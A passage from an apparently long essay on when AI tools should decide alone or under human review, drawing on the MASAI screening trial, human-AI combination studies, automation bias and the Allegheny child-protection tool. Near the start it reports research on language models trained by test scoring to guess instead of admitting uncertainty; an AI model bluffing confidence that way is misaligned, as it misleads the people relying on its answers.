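All these methods need a usable probability for each case. An AI that reads scans produces a score, which its developers can compare with biopsy results. If the luggage tool runs on a language model, the designer can prompt it for a confidence level, but the answer is more generated text. The designer needs the model to be calibrated, which means that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten.

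Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) why developers shouldn't count on this. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who tune their models to these tests are teaching them to guess. The paper proposes announcing a confidence level t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. This marking scheme applies Chow's rule. The suitcase limit of 6% corresponds to t = 94%, so the insurer's test should deduct nearly 16 points for every wrong decision.

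The insurer can check the tool's calibration by running several hundred settled claims through it, grouping them by stated confidence, and counting the mistakes in each group. If the tool is wrong on 12% of the claims where it states 95% confidence, the insurer can use the measured error rate instead of the stated confidence. If the tool states 95% for almost every claim, the figure can't separate easy claims from hard ones, and the insurer needs another signal. It could run each claim through the tool several times and send those with differing answers to a person, though this won't reveal a mistake that the tool makes every time.

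### Breast screening in the MASAI trial

Some of the best evidence on a boundary set by a score comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every scan, although radiologists are scarce and the vast majority of women screened don't have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI could decide which scans need a second reader.

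*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. A commercial AI called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. After first reading a scan that scored 8 or above, they could also switch on marks around suspicious spots.

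Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to the usual two readers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

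| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

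Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. They were the trial's main outcome because they show what screening missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more of them in the AI group. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its target but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University, which ran the trial, headlined its announcement *AI support in breast cancer screening: Fewer missed cancer cases*. The headline matches the count, 82 against 93, but the difference could easily be chance.

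Radiologists, not the AI, always decide whether to recall a woman or tell her that her scan is clear. They were told to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1% or so, except for obvious false alarms, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them. In the first 80,000 women, the AI put 490 scans in this group, and radiologists recalled 189 of the women, of whom 136 had cancer. If the AI had recalled all 490, recalls in the AI half of the trial would have risen by about a third.

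The AI does make a smaller decision alone. When it gives a scan a 9, the scan gets one reader instead of two, and nobody has to approve this. About 92% of the women in the AI group had only one reader for this reason. When the AI failed to produce a score, as it did for 0.7% of scans, the scan went to the usual two readers.

The trial is limited evidence for other clinics. Its radiologists worked at a single centre with one make of scanner and one AI, and most had long experience. The AI group also got both the sorting and the marks, so it is unclear from the trial how many of the extra cancers came from each. But the trial measured what happened to women under the whole procedure, radiologists included, unlike a test of the AI's accuracy alone. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening.

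### Whether AI should clear scans alone

Lång and colleagues also broke down the first 80,000 women's results by risk score, so the cost rule can be applied to the decision that humans still made in MASAI. The last column is based on their assumption that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Scans per cancer | Radiologist time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
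| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 | about 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | about 4 hours |
| 10 (two readers) | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | about half an hour |

If the AI cleared every scan that scored 1 to 7, radiologists would be spared about two thirds of their remaining readings, but the six women's cancers would be diagnosed later. By the cost rule, the AI should clear these scans only if one delayed diagnosis is less harmful than the loss of 100 hours of a radiologist's time. Given that trade-off, many people would keep the human reader. A clinic with too few radiologists might reasonably disagree, because its radiologists could spend those 100 hours on patients with symptoms and might find more than one cancer among them.

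*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial of this further step, in which the AI classified low-risk scans as normal with no human reading and two radiologists read the rest with its support. The researchers applied both this procedure and standard double reading to the scans of 31,301 women, so no woman depended on the AI alone. The AI procedure reduced radiologists' work by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but it also recalled 14.8% more women, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set. These extra recalls, the trial's main problem, came from the scans that radiologists read with AI support, since the scans that the AI cleared led to no recalls.

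### Why an average score cannot set the boundary

Designers can't set the boundary just by comparing an AI's published accuracy with a limit, because accuracy can vary widely between settings even for one well-studied task. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, puts the average accuracy of AI working alone at about 0.89, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a new programme should expect its own result to fall anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. Neither the year of a study nor its design explained the spread.

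Accuracy also varies between cases that look alike. In MASAI, screening found more cancers of nearly every type in the AI group, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be faint on a mammogram. That difference may be due to chance. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI would have recalled fewer women than the first reader did on first scans (7.1% against 11.8%), but more on later scans. Its recall rate was 6.3% on one manufacturer's older machines and 10.9% on its newer ones. A new version of the AI can also change the results. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the share of screen-detected cancers that scored 10 rose from 87.1% with an older version to 93.5% with a newer one, so the rule "two readers for a 10" would cover different women after an update.

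The designer therefore needs an error rate for each kind of case, which takes more testing than people expect. If the luggage tool decides 50 test claims without a mistake, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the tool's error rate is below 6%. To be as confident about each of ten categories, such as cameras, jewellery and sports equipment, the insurer needs 50 claims without a mistake in each, or 500 in total. Some categories will be too rare to test. Kelly and colleagues studied nearly 116,000 women and still had too few cancers in some groups to draw firm conclusions about those groups. A person can reasonably decide such cases until there are enough of them to measure the tool's error rate.

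Errors also accumulate over long tasks. A tool that gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time completes all ten correctly only about 90% of the time, unless it notices and repairs its own mistakes. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses time horizons to measure how long a task a model can complete. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, gave the same model's 80% horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% therefore shortens the tasks the model can complete by a factor of at least five.

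Few organisations would accept a failure rate of one in five for work that nobody checks. METR fits a curve that relates success rate to task length. Extending that curve through those two points to 94%, the success rate the luggage tool needs, gives a task length of about 37 minutes. The insurer could not use this number itself, because it is a rough extrapolation from tests that were mostly software tasks. But a designer who read only that the model can do 16 hours of work would set the limit for unattended tasks about 26 times too high.

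## Whether human review works as a safeguard

Many AI tools prepare a decision and leave a person to confirm it, which is level 3 on the five-level scale. The luggage insurer might choose this design if its tool got 8% of suitcase claims wrong, because that is above the 6% limit for acting alone. A handler would review each recommendation and accept or change it. Whether the design makes sense depends on how many of the tool's mistakes she notices.

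### The break-even catch rate

The catch rate, k, is the share of the AI's errors that a human reviewer finds and corrects. If a review costs r per claim, the expected cost of a claim is

r + (1 − k)pC

Suppose reviewing a claim takes a third of the time a handler needs to process it in full, so r is 4 euros instead of 12. With p = 8% and C = 400 euros, the tool's mistakes would cost 32 euros per claim without review. Full handling by a person costs 24 euros per claim, including the handler's own mistakes. Review is cheaper than full handling only if 4 + (1 − k)32 is less than 24, so reviewers must catch more than 37.5% of the tool's mistakes (k > 37.5%).

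| Catch rate | Cost per claim with review | Compared with the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €36.00 | Worse than the tool alone (€32) |
| 12.5% | €32.00 | Equal to the tool alone |
| 37.5% | €24.00 | Equal to full handling |
| 60% | €16.80 | Cheaper than both |
| 90% | €7.20 | Cheaper than both |

With a catch rate of 25%, the insurer would have saved more by giving the claims back to its handlers. The review could still look like a success, because the insurer could truthfully report that its reviewers had corrected a quarter of the tool's errors and cut the cost per claim from 32 to 28 euros.

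Review can also stop being worthwhile as the tool improves. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, review is the cheapest of the three arrangements while the tool's error rate is between about 1.7% and 12.5%. Below that range, review corrects too few errors to justify its 4-euro cost, and above it, too many errors get past the reviewer.

The formula assumes that the reviewer never makes a recommendation worse. If she wrongly changes 2% of the tool's correct answers, her mistakes add about 7 euros per claim and raise the catch rate she needs from 37.5% to just over 60%. A designer therefore needs to know how many errors reviewers remove minus how many they add.

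### People and AI deciding together

Researchers usually measure this net effect by comparing a person alone, an AI alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are directly relevant to human review.

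On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second difference was small but statistically significant, at 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average difference was positive, but there were too few experiments to rule out chance.

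Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more than any other factor Vaccaro and colleagues examined. When the person was better, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). They illustrate this with experiments on different tasks that used the same interface, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the net share of the AI's errors that people removed.

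| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Net share of AI errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right | −15% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right | 63% |

With the hotel reviews, people introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. If so, an organisation that adds a human reviewer because its AI has become very good may be doing so when human review no longer helps.

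The baseline in these comparisons is demanding, since a designer doesn't always know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better. An insurer that has tested both does know, but it can't assume that combining them will do better than either alone.

The 2024 results mostly concern older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers experiments with generative AI, which AI agents found and analysed. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The agents may have misread some studies, since the three researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the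 experiments probably used models that their developers have since replaced.

In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis, people improved more on their solo performance when the AI explained itself. The combinations also did better, by both measures, when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, but the findings fit the case for deferral.

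### Two opinions about one X-ray

Experiments with radiologists show that reviewers can fail to benefit from good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess past chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The revised version of August 2026 keeps both findings.

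They attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image.

To see why the second mistake matters, suppose that one in ten patients has pneumonia. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without, which raises the probability to 31%. The AI then flags the scan. If it flagged the scan because of the same shadow, the probability is still 31%. If she treats the alert as separate evidence of equal strength, she will estimate the probability at 64% and may treat a patient for pneumonia who probably doesn't have it.

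*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyzes the effects of this mistake, ignoring the overlap between a person's information and the AI's. A person who combined the two perfectly would always add something, however good the AI became. If she ignores the overlap, the AI does better without her once its ability passes a certain level. When she and the AI rely on nearly the same information, the AI reaches that level as soon as it is better than she is. This could explain the losses in experiments where the AI was the stronger party.

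Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should assign most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and seldom to a radiologist with AI help. The better results of the MASAI trial don't contradict that conclusion, because the trial did not isolate how well radiologists weighed the AI's opinion.

A later analysis of the same data, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), gives slightly more favourable results. Across all 227 radiologists, assessments agreed with those of an expert panel 90.09% of the time without AI and 90.61% with it. When Martin considered accuracy and calibration together, less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI, and so did those whose confidence matched their accuracy. An organisation choosing reviewers might therefore test how well they judge their own accuracy, as well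 as how accurate they are. But the associations were not statistically significant in some smaller groups of radiologists, and Martin did not test whether training in calibration would help. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on AI advice, also found that people gave the advice too little weight.

### Why reviewers miss errors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described the problem reviewers face. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not automate, which usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Even a motivated person cannot watch a display attentively for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Operators also get less practice at the job they may suddenly have to do. Fitts's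 report had already raised this problem for pilots, and it now concerns doctors too.

Her most awkward point for designers is that if a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, the operator has no good way to check its decisions. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. In the luggage example, a handler can easily see that 9,000 euros is too much for a suitcase, but a figure of 310 euros that should have been 210 looks normal.

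Reviewers may also fail to act on evidence in front of them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. Examples in The Straits Times column include drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers, and a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car hit an object on the road.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose correctly about 20% of the time and very experienced ones about 45%.

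Radiologists can give an AI too little weight in one experiment and too much in another because weight is an average over many cases. The same radiologist can ignore the AI when it is right about something she missed and follow it when it is wrong about something she would otherwise have got right. Urging reviewers to trust the tool more or less reduces one of these errors but makes the other more common.

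Trust also changes with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected half of them, while others accepted nearly all.

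Those figures could mean that the radiologists learned the AI was usually right, or that they stopped looking as hard. Each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled over the whole period, which could have encouraged either, and patient mortality did not change. The override rate cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures how often reviewers disagree with the AI, not whether they were right to. A fall in overrides from 30% to 12% therefore doesn't show whether reviewers are catching a larger or smaller share of the AI's errors.

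Reviewers often have too little time. The Business Times' *Red, amber or green*, a column by the technology chief of Singapore's government technology agency, describes a hypothetical claims officer who receives 500 AI recommendations each morning and has barely 20 seconds for each. Reading them all would take 2 hours and 47 minutes without a pause. If the luggage-claims tool is wrong 8% of the time, 40 of the 500 recommendations contain an error, and she could not spot many of these without opening the receipts.

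The insurer budgeted 4 euros per claim for review, which pays for 6 minutes and 40 seconds of a handler's time if 12 euros pays for 20 minutes. At that pace, 500 claims take nearly 56 hours, or a full day's work for seven people. If one person has to review them all before lunch, each claim gets about 20 seconds, which costs 20 cents. A review that short beats the tool alone if it catches just one error in 160. To beat full handling, however, it would have to catch more than a quarter of them, and 20 seconds leaves little time for that. Developers who approve a coding agent's requests all day are in much the same position.

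### Who benefits from a weak review

Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone suggests why organisations may keep relying on human review even if it often fails. Her 2019 paper contrasts it with the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver. The moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, while the person closest to the accident takes the blame.

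One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely done. Much of the public discussion afterwards concerned the pilots' mistakes, but the design had given them very little chance of doing well.

In the cost rule, C includes the blame for a wrong decision. If a handler's signature moves that blame from the insurer to her, the insurer's C falls while the traveller's loss stays the same. The insurer then has less reason to measure the catch rate, and a low rate would even be inconvenient, because it would show that the handler could not have been expected to spot the error.

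In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore make things worse, because the promise of oversight helps agencies justify using faulty tools and lets them and their suppliers avoid responsibility for the results.

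Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before the public and its representatives approve an agency's plan, the agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence for its proposed oversight. This seems right for any organisation that cites human review as its reason for using a tool with a high error rate. But evidence about reviewers is hard to gather before they have worked with the tool. An organisation could gather it through a trial in which handlers still decide every claim themselves. The laws that now require human oversight mostly leave this evidence to the organisations concerned.

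### The Allegheny screening tool

The best-known case in favour of human review comes from child protection. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When somebody reports a concern about a child, a call screener gathers the details and the tool produces a score from 1 to 20. The score uses government records to predict whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The screener and a supervisor then decide whether to investigate the family.

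According to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a score of 18 or more from the tool sets the default to "investigate" if the household includes a child under 16. A score of 12 or less sets it to "don't investigate" if all the children are at least seven. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. In the tool's early years, they overrode about a quarter of the recommendations that the county called mandatory.

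In 2022, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues reported that such disagreements had reduced racial disparity. The county then told them that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations, with these results for reports that the county could choose whether to investigate:

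| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The county never let the tool decide alone, so the middle row shows what would have happened if it had investigated every child whom the tool rated high-risk. With the workers involved, the gap was 10.8 points smaller than that, but hardly different from the gap before the tool was introduced. The workers seem to have stopped the tool from widening the gap, but there is little sign in these figures that they and the tool together narrowed it.

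The correction reversed another result. In the original paper, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using the tool. With the new data, it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about accuracy from either figure. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because workers were not trying to predict a child's removal and an investigation can affect whether a removal follows.

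The county gives the tool more of the credit. Its review cites a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues in which the racial gap in investigations among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6% to 1.8% after the tool's introduction. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises a study the county commissioned from researchers at Stanford University. In that study, the gap in investigations shrank by 32%, but the change was not statistically significant, and the county had changed other policies at the same time. The county asks whether decisions improved after 2016, while Stapleton and colleagues ask whether the tool would have done worse without people, so the answer to both questions could be yes.

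During the first year, a fault in the system showed screeners the wrong scores for some families, which allowed a cleaner test of review. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the screeners' decisions with both the displayed scores and the correct ones. The decisions followed the correct scores more closely, although the screeners had never seen them. This was possible because the screeners had also read the families' records and heard what the callers said.

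The Associated Press reported that the tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation, and that workers disagreed with its scores about a third of the time. Several families or their lawyers filed civil rights complaints in 2022, which the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023) linked to concerns about bias against people with disabilities. One came from the Hackney family, whose case is described in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*. The US Justice Department took an interest, but there seems to be no published outcome. PMC Intelligence Desk's *The Number That Knocks* (2026) says the inquiry had produced no public findings by July 2026, but it is an unsigned newsletter and so a weak source. Allegheny County's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as in use.

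*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado, covering 4,681 cases. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate, and they could look up a risk score for a random selection of families. Children in families whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

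The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that, because the score summarised a family's past, workers were freer to think about what had changed since. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the 21% figure because the tool never decided cases alone, which would have been illegal and impractical.

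Workers with independent judgement may also benefit little from a tool. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they ignored mid-range scores. When an extreme score contradicted their view, they tended to explain it away, for example by saying the algorithm relied too heavily on the past, and they seldom changed their decision. They may have been right about the algorithm, but a reviewer who always finds a reason to disregard the tool won't benefit from it when it is right.

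### What a reviewer needs

Unlike the people judging hotel reviews, the child-protection workers had evidence the AI had not seen. This is probably the most important condition for effective review. A luggage handler therefore needs the original documents as well as the data the tool extracted, and ideally something the tool never used, such as a phone call with the traveller.

When the reviewer sees the tool's output also matters. Afroogh and colleagues cite research by Dai and Singh that favours using AI as a second opinion for high-risk patients, after the specialist has made her own evaluation. A handler could likewise write down her own estimate before the tool's figure appears. That makes review nearly as expensive as full handling, so the insurer might require it only for refusals and a random sample of payments. Allegheny County protects independence by never showing the score to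 the investigator who visits the family, so a wrong score can prompt a visit but can't influence her conclusions.

Giving reviewers enough time means limiting how many recommendations each one gets, even in busy weeks. If an insurer's claims double after a summer of lost bags and the number of handlers stays the same, the time for each review halves without anyone deciding that it should. The insurer should then either let claims wait in a queue, or openly accept that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors and recalculate whether review is still better than the alternatives.

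A reviewer also needs the authority to disagree in practice as well as under the rules. Allegheny's screeners always had discretion, yet some told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. The county's review reports this too. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification, a tired handler will agree. The designer can make both take the same effort, for instance by asking for a short reason either way. Managers also have to avoid punishing handlers who overrule the tool for a sensible reason and turn out to be wrong.

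None of this guarantees that reviewers will catch a particular share of wrong recommendations, so the insurer has to measure how many they catch. The Business Times column recommends testing whether reviewers notice a plausible but wrong recommendation, look up the evidence and reject the recommendation. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The insurer could plant a few wrong recommendations among each day's claims. If a handler approved one, the insurer would remove it before it reached a traveller.

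The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, such as a misread date or a misapplied exclusion. They should also be rare, because handlers who often see absurd recommendations will become more alert than usual. Planting four errors a day among 500 claims would give 40 after two working weeks. If handlers catch 24 of the 40, the catch rate is 60%, and the insurer can be about 95% confident that the true rate lies between 45% and 74%, which is above 37.5%. If they catch 18, the range is 31% to 60%, which includes 37.5%, so the insurer needs a longer test before it can rely on the handlers.

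The same test should include some correct recommendations that look wrong, such as accepting a genuine receipt for an unusually expensive suitcase. Otherwise a handler who rejects everything suspicious would get a perfect score, and the insurer would not learn how many correct recommendations she had rejected.

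## Reasons to keep work human even when the AI is accurate

Suppose the insurer's tests show that its tool makes fewer mistakes than its handlers on hospital claims, where a traveller abroad needs approval for surgery, and that human review doesn't improve the results. Under the cost rule, the tool should then decide these claims alone. Many people would still object, even if the error rate fell further.

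People who want a human to decide a traveller's claim, even when the AI is accurate, make four arguments. Somebody must answer for the outcome, the traveller deserves a hearing from a person, contact with a person may be part of the service she paid for, and people who stop doing a job lose the skill and satisfaction that came with it. These arguments are often all called "the human touch", but they require different things. Accountability requires somebody with power over the tool and something to lose, while keeping up skill only requires handlers to decide some of the claims. A designer who knows which argument applies can sometimes satisfy it without returning every decision to a person.

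### Someone must answer for the outcome

In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft. One had handed a newsletter over to AI but still published it under their own name, so any mistake reflected on them. Another said that a person can go to jail for a terrible mistake, whereas an AI "doesn't care".

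D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, wants a human being to decide and sign every judgment. In a speech covered in Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*, he said that a language model "does not lose sleep over an innocent man in custody", whereas a judge has taken an oath, gives reasons and remains accountable through appeals.

Nobody can jail software, so some person or organisation has to answer for what it does, but they don't have to make each decision themselves. A carmaker, for example, answers for its brakes without approving every stop. The insurer could likewise accept liability for every wrong refusal, pay compensation, and make a named director responsible for the tool's error rate. The traveller would then have somebody to hold to account, and the director could do far more about a faulty tool than a handler with 20 seconds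 per claim. Adding the handler's signature might even weaken accountability by making her the crumple zone that Elish described.

Accountability still gives two reasons for a person to decide individual cases. First, the traveller may want to know why the insurer refused her, and a cheque from the director doesn't tell her. Second, Choudhuri and colleagues draw on research in which people who expect to justify a decision think about it more carefully and self-critically, while those who have to justify it only after learning the result tend to defend it. If a patch goes live unless the developer stops it, she may not have to justify it until it has broken something.

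One proposal is to hold developers responsible for how they reviewed a patch as well as for how it turned out. This seems fairer than blaming them for outcomes alone, since a reviewer who could not have foreseen a failure could still have opened the file. The proposal only works if reviewers have time to do that.

### The right to a hearing in Singapore's courts

Judges have been more explicit than most professionals about which work they would keep for humans, however accurate AI is. In an interview covered in The Star's *Truth decay, echo chambers a challenge for Singapore courts* (2026), Singapore's Chief Justice, Sundaresh Menon, described a "traffic light model" for using AI in court.

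| Colour | The courts' position | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Green | In use | Translating documents and summarising each side's case in the Small Claims Tribunals, where people appear without lawyers |
| Amber | Under cautious evaluation | Helping people without lawyers to organise their arguments |
| Red | Not under consideration | Deciding cases and predicting their outcomes |

The Business Times columnist who recommends this model to companies says explicitly that the red category does not depend on error rates. Even if AI could predict a case's outcome accurately, the columnist writes, letting it decide would compromise judicial integrity. Anyone who comes before a judge is entitled to believe that somebody considered the case, understood what was at stake and weighed the evidence.

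Menon gave his own reasons in a speech to Australian judges in October 2026, summarised in the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026). He argued that sound adjudication requires judicial integrity, procedural fairness and institutional effectiveness. AI mostly helps with effectiveness, because it is fast, works at scale and is generally reliable, but effectiveness alone cannot justify every use. He also said that AI cannot bear judicial responsibility or replicate "the human encounter at the heart of a fair hearing".

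In the same speech he split judging into parts, much as Parasuraman and colleagues split work into stages. He thought the case for AI was strongest in acquiring information, weaker in analysing it or proposing an outcome, and weakest in formulating the judge's reasons. In a September lecture quoted by The Business Times, Menon explained that judicial authority rests on reasons as well as outcomes, because the parties need to understand a decision, challenge its errors and seek review. If a judge picked the winner and AI wrote the reasons, the loser would be appealing against arguments that the judge may never have considered.

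The boundary of the red category is not entirely clear. CNA's *Could there be judges without law degrees?* describes algorithms that Singapore's courts developed for motor accident claims. They use details such as the type of collision and the damage to narrow down the likely outcomes in court, so that people can decide whether to settle. In the lecture *Judicial Leadership*, Menon (2025) found it easy to imagine AI giving parties a preliminary, non-binding evaluation of their dispute. Both uses inform the parties without changing the judge's role. Still, if a driver settles because software estimates her likely award at 4,000 dollars, a prediction has in effect ended her case without anyone hearing it.

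### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that a general right to a human decision has a sound basis. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examined four possible justifications and found none sufficient. The insurer's hospital claims roughly illustrate the difficulty with each.

- **Accuracy.** If handlers make more mistakes than the tool, a concern for accuracy counts against the human decision.
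- **Participation and reasons.** The traveller may want to give her side and learn why she lost. But a handler who reads a form and sends a standard letter offers her neither, and a designer can build some of both into an automated process.
- **Individual treatment.** A tool judges the traveller by patterns in other people's claims. Experienced handlers do much the same when they say that a claim "looks like" a fraud.
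- **Effects on other people.** Automated refusals might damage public trust in insurers, for example. Whether they do depends on the system and the place, so this can't support a right that applies everywhere.

Huq would instead base the limits of machine decisions on what predictive tools can technically do. Within those limits, he would address discrimination, privacy and due process mostly through a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

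His argument works well against a right that covers every decision by every official, but it is less convincing against the narrower claim about trials. A defendant who asks a judge for mercy may care that the listener knows what losing ten years would mean, even if software would have chosen the same sentence. According to Lawyers Weekly's *The AI fear keeping a chief justice up at night*, Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, fears that AI might one day produce fairer and more predictable outcomes than human judges ever could. If that happened, the case for human judges would rest largely on the value of being heard by a person, and error rates can't show whether that would be enough.

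Even if people should get a human hearing, that justifies keeping much less work human than people usually claim. The argument applies only where somebody actually listens. An official who clears 500 files in a morning isn't listening to anyone, so replacing her with software doesn't take away a hearing, though it does take away a job and perhaps a safeguard.

### When the decision rests on a prediction

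Some objections apply only to tools that predict what a person will do and decide her treatment on that basis. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan call this "predictive optimization". In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), they reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight consequential uses, and found that the same seven objections applied to all of them. The table applies the objections to a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The last column shows whether each objection would remain if the predictions were accurate.

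| Objection | For a pretrial score | Remains if predictions are accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A reminder or a lift to court might work as well as detention | Yes |
| The tool predicts something other than what matters | Arrests depend partly on where the police patrol | Yes, if "accurate" means accurate about arrests |
| New cases differ from the training data | The tool learned from another city or decade | No |
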